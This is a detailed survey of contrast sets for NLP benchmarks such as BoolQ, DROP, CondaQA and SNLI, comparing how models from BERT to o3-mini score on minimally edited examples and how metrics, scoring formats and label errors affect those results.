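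So it matters most whether the edits removed the accidental patterns without creating new ones. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, edits to biased data remove the link between single words and labels only if they reverse the label half the time or change every feature of every example. The second option is impossible in practice. One of the assumptions is that an edit's effect on the label is independent of which words it changes. Gardner and colleagues doubt that human editors could ever meet the assumptions, so they treat the result as a guideline.

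BoolQ came close to this guideline. For the median word in its edited questions, the answer had changed 43% of the time. Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with one answer, but almost none in the edited questions were. IMDb did not come close, since every edit reversed the label. Its edited reviews had about as many associations between words and labels as the originals.

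The BoolQ result is less conclusive than it looks, because the test finds fewer associations in small datasets. A word is flagged when its share of examples with one label exceeds

1/2 + z / (2√n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs and z sets the strictness of the test. With z = 3, a word that occurs 25 times must go with one label 80% of the time, but a word that occurs 2,500 times needs only 53%. A set of 339 questions would therefore tend to look clean even if its editors had introduced some habits of their own.

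The IMDb result suggests that its contrast set is a fairly easy test for a model that mostly counts favourable and unfavourable words. An editor who turns a bad review into a good one usually replaces unfavourable words with favourable ones, so such a model will often still classify the edited review correctly. BERT's 9.6-point drop may therefore understate how much it relied on such words.

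## How have later models done on the same ten sets?

Later models have often scored higher on the contrast sets than the 2020 models did. But researchers have changed the metric, the scoring or the prompt almost every time, so few of the new scores are directly comparable with the old ones.

### A model that never trained on DROP

In *UNIFIEDQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) presented UnifiedQA, a single model that answers many kinds of questions. They trained the language model T5 further on eight question-answering datasets, including BoolQ but not DROP, Quoref or ROPES, so UnifiedQA could not have learned patterns from those three benchmarks' training questions.

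The model comes in five sizes, the largest with 11 billion parameters. Each cell gives the score on the original examples, then the score on the edited ones.

| Model | DROP | Quoref | ROPES | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, small | 14.6 → 17.2 | 25.6 → 27.6 | 31.0 → 32.9 | 77.1 → 58.1 |
| UnifiedQA, base | 19.7 → 23.7 | 40.0 → 38.5 | 33.9 → 28.4 | 82.5 → 61.9 |
| UnifiedQA, large | 24.6 → 30.7 | 45.5 → 42.1 | 47.7 → 37.9 | 86.1 → 73.0 |
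| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 28.5 → 33.9 | 60.4 → 54.7 | 48.7 → 43.1 | 89.3 → 77.0 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 32.5 → 40.1 | 63.5 → 55.3 | 67.0 → 45.5 | 90.2 → 80.4 |
| Model tested by Gardner and colleagues | 79.9 → 54.2 | 70.5 → 55.4 | 47.7 → 32.5 | 86.1 → 71.1 |

Another table in the paper gives 40.9 and 45.6 for the largest model on the edited DROP and ROPES questions, a difference too small to matter.

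Khashabi and colleagues used the same metrics as Gardner and colleagues for Quoref (F1) and BoolQ (accuracy), but not for ROPES and DROP. For ROPES, they used F1 instead of the stricter exact match, so UnifiedQA's 45.5 is not clearly better than RoBERTa's 32.5. For DROP, they used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the gold answer share in the same order. Both of UnifiedQA's DROP scores use this metric, so the rise from 32.5 to 40.1 is not caused by a change of metric.

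### Why did the DROP score go up?

UnifiedQA gained points on the edited DROP questions at all five sizes, while MTMSN, the model tested in 2020, lost points. This suggests that the edits did not make the questions harder for every model. One explanation is that MTMSN had learned patterns from DROP's training questions that the edits broke, and UnifiedQA had not.

However, UnifiedQA was weak at DROP, and a change in the mix of answers could also explain the rise. The model's training data did not focus on arithmetic, so it probably got most of its points from questions whose answers are words in the passage. The editors created more of these questions when they changed "How many countries" to "Which countries". The average gold answer is 1.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) long in DROP and 2.1 in its contrast set, which suggests the contrast set has fewer numerical answers.

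A modest drop in the share of numerical answers would be enough to raise the score. Suppose UnifiedQA scores 10 on questions with numerical answers and 69 on the rest. It averages 32 if 62% of the answers are numbers, as in DROP's development data, and 40 if only 49% are, with no change in its ability or in the difficulty of either kind of question. The contrast set is public, so anyone could count its numerical answers to check whether the share fell that far.

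The rise also depends on the model's training data. A version of UnifiedQA trained only on datasets whose answers are copied from the passage scored 24.6 on DROP and 24.2 on its contrast set. The rise is therefore weak evidence that MTMSN relied on shortcuts, but it shows that the edited questions were not harder for every model.

### Quoref, ROPES and BoolQ

On Quoref's edited questions, the largest UnifiedQA scored 55.3, almost the same as XLNet's 55.4, even though XLNet had been trained on Quoref and scored 7 points higher on the original questions. That training may therefore have given XLNet an advantage only on the original questions. UnifiedQA is a much larger model, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

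UnifiedQA dropped 8.2 points on Quoref, also close to the 6.8 points that people lost. Shortcuts learned from Quoref's training data can't explain either drop, so harder questions may account for roughly half of XLNet's 15.1-point drop.

UnifiedQA, which had not trained on ROPES, lost 21.5 points on its contrast set, more than RoBERTa's 15.2. Part of that drop may be because UnifiedQA's original score of 67.0 is for a full evaluation set, while the questions chosen for editing appear to be 7 or 8 points harder than average. The model's general knowledge may also have led it to wrong answers where an edited passage reverses a scientific fact.

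UnifiedQA was trained on BoolQ, and its largest version's error rate doubled from 9.8% on the original questions to 19.6% on the edited ones. RoBERTa's error rate had also doubled. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by about 20 points for the two smallest versions and 9.8 points for the largest. The version named "large" matched RoBERTa's 86.1% on the original questions and scored 73.0% on the edited ones, against RoBERTa's 71.1%. These comparisons are approximate because Khashabi and colleagues list 461 questions in the BoolQ contrast set, while the 2020 results cover 339.

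More varied training data seems to have helped most with the edited questions. A small T5 trained only on BoolQ scored 76.4 on the originals and 53.4 on the edits. When the researchers added NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the scores rose to 78.9 and 61.0.

### HELM's worst-case scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, compared 30 language models on a wide range of tasks. The researchers put five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on each benchmark.

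The researchers wanted to know how models respond to two kinds of change in an input. A program can easily make harmless changes, such as typing errors or missing capitals, that should leave the answer the same. Changes that alter the answer are much harder to automate, so they used contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb, the two benchmarks in their collection that had them. They left out the BoolQ edits that keep the original answer.

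HELM's robustness score is a worst-case score, so a model gets credit for an example only if it gets every version right. Contrast consistency is similar, and both tend to be lower than ordinary accuracy for this reason.

All the models' scores fell significantly on BoolQ. On IMDb, several models with moderate accuracy had very low robustness. For example, babbage, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 52% for accuracy and 8.6% for robustness. Tossing a coin for each version of a review would give a robustness of about 25%, so babbage must usually have given both versions the same label.

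Harmless changes had much less effect. They lowered the IMDb score of GLM, an open model with 130 billion parameters, by 1.7%. HELM concludes that automated tests may underestimate how fragile models are, and that contrast sets may be needed to expose the problem fully.

### ChatGPT

Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, applied HELM's approach to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT no worked examples in its prompt, while the two comparison models had five.

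| Model | IMDb, original | IMDb, contrast | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.0 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| InstructGPT | 93.2 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| GLM | 95.2 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 68.5 |

ChatGPT lost less than a point on each benchmark, whereas BERT had lost 9.6 points on IMDb and RoBERTa 15.0 on BoolQ. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because only a small share of the examples in each benchmark have edited versions, and Zhuo and colleagues do not say how many of those examples were in their samples. If they averaged in examples with no edited version, every measured drop would be too small. Still, GLM lost 11 points on BoolQ, so the test could detect a large drop.

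### A test suite for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but does not specify how to measure this. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's requirements into technical ones and chose benchmarks for each. Their framework is not an official compliance test. Two of its five benchmarks for "robustness and predictability" are the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets.

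The format differs from the 2020 one. For BoolQ, the prompt contains the passage, the original question with its correct answer, and then the edited question. The model answers only the edited question, whose correct answer is always the opposite of the one shown. The IMDb test uses a similar format. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which also used the experts' IMDb edits, instead evaluated its three models on the original and edited reviews separately.

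When the prompt includes the original answer, a model can, without reading the passage, score 100% by always reversing that answer or 0% by always copying it. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model detects that the edit changes the answer, rather than whether it could answer the edited question without being given the original answer.

| Model | BoolQ contrast set | IMDb contrast set |
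|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 71.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | 65.0 | 42.0 |
| Yi-34B | 56.7 | 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.3 | 48.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Mistral-7B scored 12% on IMDb, where guessing would score 50%, so confusion about the reviews can't be the only explanation. Unless many of its responses were unusable, it gave most of the edited reviews the original review's label.

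GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores also suggest that the format matters a lot. It belongs to the same family as the ChatGPT model that Zhuo and colleagues tested, yet it scored 54.5 on IMDb and 65.0 on BoolQ, compared with ChatGPT's 95.7 and 94.2. Even allowing for diluted drops in the ChatGPT test, it is hard to believe that GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely tell a positive film review from a negative one. A tendency to copy from the prompt is a weakness, but not one that contrast sets were meant to reveal.

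The samples also appear to be small, since every BoolQ score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 60, and every IMDb score matches a whole number out of 200. With 60 questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the BoolQ results can't show which of the models in the middle of the table is better.

### DROP in 2025

Gill and colleagues tested two newer models on the DROP contrast set: o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On the original questions that the experts had edited, o3-mini had an F1 of 84.3 and Llama had 70.9. Consistency was 53.5% for o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama.

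Consistency on DROP is 31 points below F1 for o3-mini and 35 points below for Llama, but most of each gap could come from the stricter scoring. F1 is averaged over single answers, while a set counts toward consistency only if every answer in it is correct, so consistency would usually be lower even if the edited questions were exactly as easy as the originals. A DROP set has 2.5 questions on average, counting the original. If o3-mini answered each one correctly 84.3% of the time, and its errors were independent, its consistency would be about 65%. The same calculation gives 42% for Llama.

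We can also estimate the missing scores on the edited questions from consistency. If errors were independent, o3-mini would have answered about 74% of them correctly and Llama about 63%, drops of 10 and 8 points. These estimates are probably too favourable, since the same method gives 62 for MTMSN, which actually scored 54.2. The newer models' drops may well be smaller than MTMSN's 25.7 points, but we would need their scores on the edited questions to confirm that.

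Llama's consistency is slightly below the 39.0 that MTMSN achieved in 2020. This is less surprising given that MTMSN was designed for arithmetic and trained on DROP. The two teams may also have used different rules for counting an answer as correct.

These 2025 results appear to be the most recent published for any of the ten sets as of 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so current models may be able to score higher than 53.5%.

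### Could newer models have seen the answers?

The contrast sets and their answers have been on the public web since 2020. Developers train language models on web text, so ChatGPT and every model after it may have seen the edited examples during training. Google trained T5, the base model for UnifiedQA, before the contrast sets existed.

Memorisation could raise or lower a model's score on the edited examples. A model that had memorised them would score too well, which would hide a real weakness. But the original examples have been online for longer, and probably in more places. A model that had memorised only the originals might give the old answer to an edited question, so its accuracy drop would overstate its weakness.

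One way to test whether a model has memorised any of the 2020 edits would be to write new edits of the same kinds for the same pivots. If the model did much better on the 2020 edits than on equally difficult new ones, it had probably memorised some of the 2020 edits.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for memorisation with questions from outside the ten contrast sets. It reworded them without changing their answers, on the theory that a model relying on memory would do worse on unfamiliar wording. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions referred to things indirectly. Llama-3.3-70B lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so the losses do not prove memorisation. They also do not show whether Llama had seen the edited DROP questions, which were not part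 of the test.

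## What contrast sets were later built for question answering?

From 2020 on, crowd workers, programs and language models wrote most of the new contrast sets for question answering. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) used crowd workers to edit BoolQ questions. *TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) introduced new benchmarks for which crowd workers wrote both the original questions and the contrasts. *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) edited questions with a program, and Gill and colleagues had a language model write both the questions and the edits.

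| Contrast set | Who wrote the edits | What they changed | Who checked them | A strong model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ crowd edits | Crowd workers | The question | Several workers answered every question | RoBERTa: 68.7% accuracy | 89.4% |
| TORQUE | Crowd workers | The time relation in the question | Two workers checked answers for a fifth of the articles | RoBERTa: 34.5% consistency | 82.5% |
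| Break, Perturb, Build (DROP part) | A program | A reasoning step in the question | Three workers judged each example in a sample of 1,235 | TASE, a system based on RoBERTa: 54.8 F1 | – |
| CondaQA | Crowd workers | A negated statement in the passage | Five workers answered every test question | UnifiedQA-v2: 42.2% consistency | 81.6% |
| Gill and colleagues (DROP part) | GPT-4 Turbo | The question | One researcher, then three crowd workers | GPT-4o: 60% consistency | – |

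The metrics and set sizes differ, so the table doesn't rank these contrast sets by difficulty.

### Crowd workers on BoolQ

Khashabi and colleagues released their BoolQ edits in the same month as the contrast-set paper. They wanted a cheaper way to build training data. Each worker saw a paragraph, a question and its answer, and changed the question so that the answer flipped, adding or removing at most four words. For example, the answer to "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" is no, but it becomes yes if the question asks whether there was a season 3.

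The experts had avoided using a model to choose their edits. Khashabi and colleagues instead told workers to keep editing a question until RoBERTa had low confidence in the right answer, even if it still chose that answer.

Three other workers then answered each edited question or marked it as unanswerable from the paragraph. They could see the other versions of the question, so a second round checked that each one made sense on its own. The researchers dropped questions on which people disagreed, leaving 17,323 questions in 4,064 sets.

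They tested a RoBERTa model trained on the original BoolQ, and used the experts' contrast set as a second test of robustness:

| Test questions | RoBERTa | People | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1 | 89.0 | 62.2 |
| Crowd edits | 68.7 | 89.4 | 53.2 |
| Expert edits | 71.1 | – | 50.7 |

Nobody has measured how well people do on the experts' BoolQ edits, so the 89.4 is the best available evidence that small changes to these questions don't make them harder for people. That figure makes people look more accurate than they are, though, because it comes from the majority answer of five people, and the earlier checks had already removed questions that people disagreed about.

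The last column suggests another reason for the drops. Flipping answers makes "yes" and "no" about equally common, so a model can no longer gain much by leaning towards the more common one.

The crowd set also appears to include the original questions. If RoBERTa answered 86.1% of those correctly, its accuracy on the edited questions alone was about 63%. Either way, it scored lower on the crowd workers' edits than on the experts', the reverse of BERT's results on IMDb. But the crowd workers had RoBERTa as a guide, so their edits targeted its weaknesses.

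Khashabi and colleagues also measured consistency in a way that depends less on the size of a set. For a given k, they took every group of k questions within a set and calculated the share of groups in which a model got all k right. People's scores fell as k grew, but RoBERTa's fell faster.

### Contrasts from the start

Gardner and colleagues wanted dataset makers to release contrast sets with their benchmarks. Matt Gardner later co-wrote two benchmarks, TORQUE and CondaQA, that did something close to this.

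TORQUE questions ask which events in a two-sentence news passage happened before, after or during another event. Workers marked the events in a passage, wrote a question and selected every event that answered it. They then changed the time relation to produce a question with a different answer. For example, if asked what happened after he ate in "He ate his breakfast and went out," a model can answer "went" simply because it is the only other event. The contrasting question, what happened before he ate, has no answer in the passage.

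Workers had to write at least 12 questions for each passage they used and earned 50 cents for each extra one, which encouraged them to create such contrasts by modifying existing questions instead of inventing new ones. Half of the 21,200 questions they wrote are modifications.

Ning and colleagues had two more workers check the answers for a fifth of the articles, and planted random answers to catch careless checkers. The checkers accepted 12.3% of the planted answers. This rate doesn't suggest carelessness, because the researchers inspected 100 questions themselves and found that 11.6% of the planted answers happened to be correct.

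CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negated statement. Thirty-six crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and edited each one in three ways:

- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but changes how the passage expresses the negation, for example by replacing "uncommon" with "rare".
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a musician's possessions, with the exception of a guitar and a car. The edit adds the guitar to the losses, so only the car survives.
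- An affirmative edit undoes the negation, for example by changing "rarely" to "often".

The worker then wrote at least three questions about the implications of the original statement and answered them for all four passages. One question might be whether the musician could use his guitar after the fire, and the answer is yes for the original passage and no after the scope edit. Scope edits changed 70.6% of the answers and affirmative edits changed 77.7%.

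Ravichander and colleagues checked the development and test questions by having five people answer each one, and kept those on which at least four agreed. They reviewed "don't know" answers themselves, because this rule would have removed most of them. In all, they discarded 1,160 test questions.

This filter also raises the human score, which appears to be calculated from the same five answers. Each person's answer counts as correct if it matches the most common answer among the other four. When four people agree and one doesn't, the four count as right and the fifth as wrong, so people score at least 80% on any question that passed the filter. Overall human accuracy was 91.9%.

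### What the scores on these benchmarks measure

Neither TORQUE nor CondaQA produces an accuracy drop like those of the ten original contrast sets, because their training questions contain the same kinds of contrasts as their test questions. The test sets are i.i.d. with the training sets, so a low score can't come from an unfamiliar kind of edit.

RoBERTa-large matched the gold answers exactly on 51.1% of TORQUE's test questions and was consistent on 34.5% of the sets. Halving its training data lowered its scores only slightly, so more examples of the same kind would probably not help much. The human scores, 84.5% for exact match and 82.5% for consistency, come from one researcher who answered 100 questions. These two scores are close partly because an exact match requires every event to be right, while consistency accepts any answer with an F1 of at least 80.

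The best model on CondaQA was a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA-v2, a successor to UnifiedQA. It answered 73.3% of questions correctly and got all four passages right in 42.2% of sets. People got all four right in 81.6% of sets, so the model trailed them by 39 points on this measure, compared with 19 points in accuracy. The size of the sets can explain the wider gap. If errors were independent, the model would get all four right in 29% of sets and people in 71%, a gap of 42 points.

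When the model had answered a question correctly for the original passage, it was also right for 91.0% of the scope edits that kept the answer, but for only 63.2% of those that changed it. Like the parser, it tended to keep its old answer, though far less often. Ravichander and colleagues also looked at 1,080 pairs in which undoing the negation changed the correct answer, and the model changed its own answer in 43.5% of them.

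A model given only the questions, without the passages, had an accuracy of 52.3%, slightly better than the 47.8% for always answering "No". Its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answered every question correctly, was only 11.8%.

CondaQA remains in use. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports earlier results in which additionally training RoBERTa to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation raised its consistency from 13.6% to 33.5%. In the paper's own experiments, BERT improved most when those negations were prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless", but its consistency rose only from 2.2% to 6.7%.

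Larger models' consistency scores depend heavily on the test format. On CondaQA's development set, Gill and colleagues measured a consistency of 48.5% for Llama-3.3-70B when all four passages were in one chat and 36.2% when each passage had its own chat. For o3-mini, the figures were 45.9% and 40.3%. Presenting the versions together probably makes the edits easier to detect.

Newer models still have trouble with negation in other tests. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases after the researchers negated the prompt. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered reworded logic questions consistently 94% of the time for syllogisms but only 50% for nested negations. Neither test used CondaQA, so the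 results don't show how these models would score on it.

### Edits made by a program

Gardner and colleagues had doubted that a program could reliably change correct answers without being able to do the task. Break, Perturb, Build partly avoids this problem by starting from a question whose answer is already known. It has four steps:

1. A trained model breaks the question into reasoning steps. For "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?", the steps are to find each founding date and then pick the earlier one.
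2. A rule alters one of the steps. In this example, it replaces picking the earlier date with subtracting one date from the other.
3. A second trained model turns the altered steps into a new question: "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"
4. The program computes the new answer. Sometimes the old answer is enough. If the rule changes "younger" to "older" in a question about two singers, the new answer is the other singer. Otherwise, a reading model answers each step and the program does any arithmetic.

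Some rules change a question by swapping addition and subtraction, removing a step, or adding a comparison that makes it a yes/no question. Only 5.8% of the new DROP answers needed the reading model.

Geva and colleagues produced 61,231 examples, about 65 times as many as the experts wrote, from 6,053 of DROP's development questions. But 92% of the examples are yes/no questions made by a single rule. For instance, the rule turns "How many touchdowns were there in the first quarter?" into a question about whether there were two. The other rules produced about 5,000 examples.

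Crowd workers judged 85% of a sample of 1,235 DROP examples valid. They approved 97% of the added yes/no comparisons, but only 55% of the examples where the rule changed the type of the last step, as in the gallery question.

The median check took 31 seconds, which Geva and colleagues describe as roughly ten times faster than writing edits by hand. The time saved is smaller for DROP, where the experts reported hours that work out to about one minute per edit. Three workers checked each generated example, so if each took 31 seconds, checking an example took 93 seconds of labour, more than the experts spent writing one.

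### How much of TASE's fall came from bad examples?

TASE is RoBERTa with added components for extracting phrases, doing arithmetic and counting. Its F1 fell from 83.5 on DROP's development questions to 54.8 on the generated ones. The second score covers only about 5,000 of the 61,000 generated examples. The rest are yes/no questions, which were left out because DROP has none from which TASE could have learned to answer them.

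Invalid examples account for much of the drop. TASE scored 65.9 on examples that workers had approved, about 9 points higher than the 57.3 it scored on unchecked examples with the same mix of rules. On approved examples, its score dropped by 17.6 points instead of 28.7.

TASE did worst when the program removed a reasoning step, losing almost 50 points. One such edit cuts "excluding seniors" from a question about a town's adult population. The new question should be easier for a person, so added difficulty can't explain the loss. UnifiedQA, a general-purpose model, did at least as well on these questions as on the originals, which suggests that TASE had become too specialised in the multi-step questions of DROP's training data.

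### Does training on edits help with the experts' edits?

Models improve on a kind of edit after training on it, but they may only have learned the editor's habits. The experts' contrast sets provide an independent test. Geva and colleagues added generated examples to DROP's training data, and Khashabi and colleagues combined BoolQ's training data with their crowd edits.

| Model and added training data | Edits of the same kind | Expert edits |
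|---|---|---|
| TASE, program's edits | 54.8 → 66.5 | 60.4 → 61.1 |
| RoBERTa, crowd workers' edits | 68.7 → 81.1 | 71.1 → 76.4 |

TASE gained 11.7 points on the program's edits and almost nothing on the experts' edits. A version of UnifiedQA trained on DROP didn't improve on the expert set either, going from 30.0 to 29.6. The generated examples evidently taught TASE to handle the program's few rules without making it much better at reading questions in general.

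The result may also be due to differences between the expert and automatic edits. Experts made three main types of edit to DROP, and only one of them, inverting the meaning, closely matches any of the program's rules. A high score on automatic edits is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle expert edits, even on the same benchmark.

The crowd workers' edits transferred better, but the evidence is modest. The 5.3-point gain is 18 more correct answers out of 339. RoBERTa also had far more training data in total. When trained on the crowd set alone, it scored 69.3 on the expert edits, slightly below the model trained on BoolQ.

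Khashabi and colleagues' case for edits is mainly about cost. Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs r units, and each set contains c questions, including the original. A budget of b then buys

N = bc / (1 + (c − 1)r)

questions. They paid $0.20 per edit and estimated that a new question would cost $0.60, so r is about one third. With sets of four, a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 questions in total. They estimate that spending the money this way would improve results by about 10% on the experts' BoolQ edits and 5% on yes/no questions from another benchmark, MultiRC. When edits cost as much as new questions, there was little difference between the two kinds of training data.

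### Edits written by a language model

Gill and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace the people who write such benchmarks. They gave passages from CondaQA and DROP to GPT-4 Turbo and had it write new questions and edits following the original guidelines.

When prompted with CondaQA's full instructions for crowd workers, the model produced only 3 valid questions out of 16 and no valid scope edits out of 16. The researchers therefore divided each task into smaller steps. For a scope edit, the model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then edited the passage to change that answer. For questions, it wrote eight candidates, and the researchers used further calls to the model to filter out the unsuitable ones.

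One researcher judged 16 outputs from each promising prompt and then 100 or more from the best. The final prompts produced valid output at these rates:

| Generated text | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 96.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 88.6% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP edits that add reasoning steps | 65.0% |
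| DROP edits that change the order of events | 86.0% |

The lowest rate was for adding reasoning steps, the experts' most frequent change to DROP.

Next, 16 NLP researchers compared generated and human-written versions in random order and chose the one that better followed the guidelines. They preferred the generated paraphrase edits by 32% to 19%, with the remaining comparisons tied. They were almost evenly split on scope edits and CondaQA questions, and they preferred the human-written DROP edits by 34% to 19%. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated edits were generally preferred, which is too strong for DROP, but the 16 researchers clearly did not judge the generated text inferior overall.

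They attribute the preference to simplicity. The model followed the definition of each edit closely, while people interpreted it more freely and added flourishes. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones.

### Valid but easier

Most models scored higher on the generated versions. GPT-4o answered both the question and its edited version correctly in 60% of generated DROP pairs, compared with 34% of human-written pairs. With about 50 pairs of each kind, the 26-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Every other model tested also did significantly better on the generated DROP questions.

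The size of the difference is less certain. The human-written pairs came from pivots that were unusually hard for GPT-4o even before editing. Three crowd workers also answered each generated question, and at least two had to agree for it to be kept. This extra filter would have removed confusing questions from the generated set only.

The CondaQA results are more mixed. These scores are for separate chats:

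| Model | Accuracy, human-written | Accuracy, generated | Consistency, human-written | Consistency, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.8 | 79.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 81.4 | 20.9 | 34.1 |
| o3-mini | 67.8 | 81.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 81.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.1 | 83.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

Llama is the exception, with slightly lower scores on the generated version. It had trouble with affirmative edits, where its consistency was 55.1% on human-written pairs and 40.4% on generated ones. In the main experiment, both Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash had significantly lower consistency on the generated sets. Gill and colleagues looked through the models' answers but found no reason for this.

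They also warn that generated benchmarks can rank models differently from human-written ones. Qwen, for example, went from last to first in accuracy. The models' order on the generated questions means very little, because there were only 59 questions and all five scores correspond to 47, 48 or 49 correct answers. On the human-written questions, the scores ranged from 39 to 49 correct, so the generated questions were worse at separating the models, whether or not they changed the true ranking.

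Question length may explain some of the difference in difficulty. Ravichander and colleagues had found that UnifiedQA-v2 did worse on longer CondaQA questions, though people could still answer them reliably. If length did matter, the simplicity that appealed to the researchers also made the questions easier for models.

To keep revising their prompts until the questions were hard enough, Gill and colleagues would have needed people to check and answer the questions in each round. The 1,242 answers they collected had already cost $1,744. Choosing prompts by how often models failed would also have brought back the bias that the original experts avoided by not consulting a model.

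## What contrast sets exist for natural language inference and other tasks?

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten benchmarks in 2020, but none was a natural language inference (NLI) dataset like SNLI, where models classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The closest is PERSPECTRUM, where models classify whether an argument supports or opposes a claim, but an argument can support a claim without entailing it.

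In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers revise some SNLI examples. Several later teams made NLI contrast sets with grammar rules or language models instead, which is much faster but leaves more doubt about whether the new gold labels are right.

### Edits by grammar rule

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a hand-built grammar of English that took more than twenty years to develop. Their program, LIT, edits a sentence in four steps:

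1. The grammar converts the sentence into a structure that represents its meaning, including who did what and when.
2. A rule alters the structure, for instance by changing the tense or adding "may".
3. The grammar generates the sentences that express the altered structure.
4. The language model GPT-2 picks the most natural one.

The grammar keeps nearly all the results grammatical, but they don't always make sense. One pair of rules turns "A woman is playing a board game" into "It is a board game that is playing a woman". The problem comes from the rule that swaps subject and object, which Li and colleagues didn't use in their NLI tests.

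Another set of rules determines the new label. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not, so adding "may" to the premise changes the label to neutral. Moving the premise and hypothesis to different times also makes the label neutral. Putting both sentences in the passive, or rewriting both in the form "It is Alice who...", should leave the label unchanged.

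Li and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on edits of MNLI, an NLI dataset with more varied texts than SNLI. The last column shows the model's accuracy after they added LIT's edits of the training examples to the training data.

| Edit | Correct label | Originals | Edits | Edits, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" added to the premise | Becomes neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| Premise in the future, hypothesis in the past | Becomes neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 | 99.1 |
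| Premise in the past, hypothesis in the future | Becomes neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
| Both sentences in the form "It is ... who" | Unchanged | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Both sentences in the passive | Unchanged | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with 79% of the labels. They agreed with 92% of the labels that the rules left unchanged but only 76% of those that the rules changed. One reason is that the tense rule has exceptions. For example, "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating", although the two sentences describe different times.

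This check is useful because it gives an error rate, though a high one. A model that always agreed with the experts would score about 76% on the edits that change the label. Wrong labels therefore explain some of RoBERTa's drop, but not scores as low as 5% or 15%. The training data also had few relevant examples. Of the MNLI sentences that the grammar could analyse, only 0.6% used "may" in this sense and 3% were in the future tense.

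The scores after extra training are less impressive than they look. RoBERTa's labels matched the rules' labels 99% of the time, far more often than the experts' did, so it must have learned the rules' mistakes too. The correct label in all three of these rows is "neutral", and a model can predict it from the word "may" or a mismatch in tense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised this trick.

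LIT could edit only about a fifth of the sentence pairs in either dataset. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the results mostly reflect how models handle simple ones.

### Two small studies of SNLI

Two studies from 2025 tested ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on edited SNLI examples. One of them, *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025), used LIT to make 14,363 examples, on which the model scored 74.9%, compared with 89.8% on SNLI.

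The large sample reduces the margin of error to 0.7 points, but it doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and Petrov reports no check of them. With three possible labels instead of two, the share of randomly wrong labels that would explain a whole drop from s to t is

e = 2(s − t) / (3s − 1).

A label error rate of 18% would be enough to produce the 14.9-point drop in Petrov's scores. LIT's own experts rejected 21% of its labels, so label errors alone could account for the whole drop.

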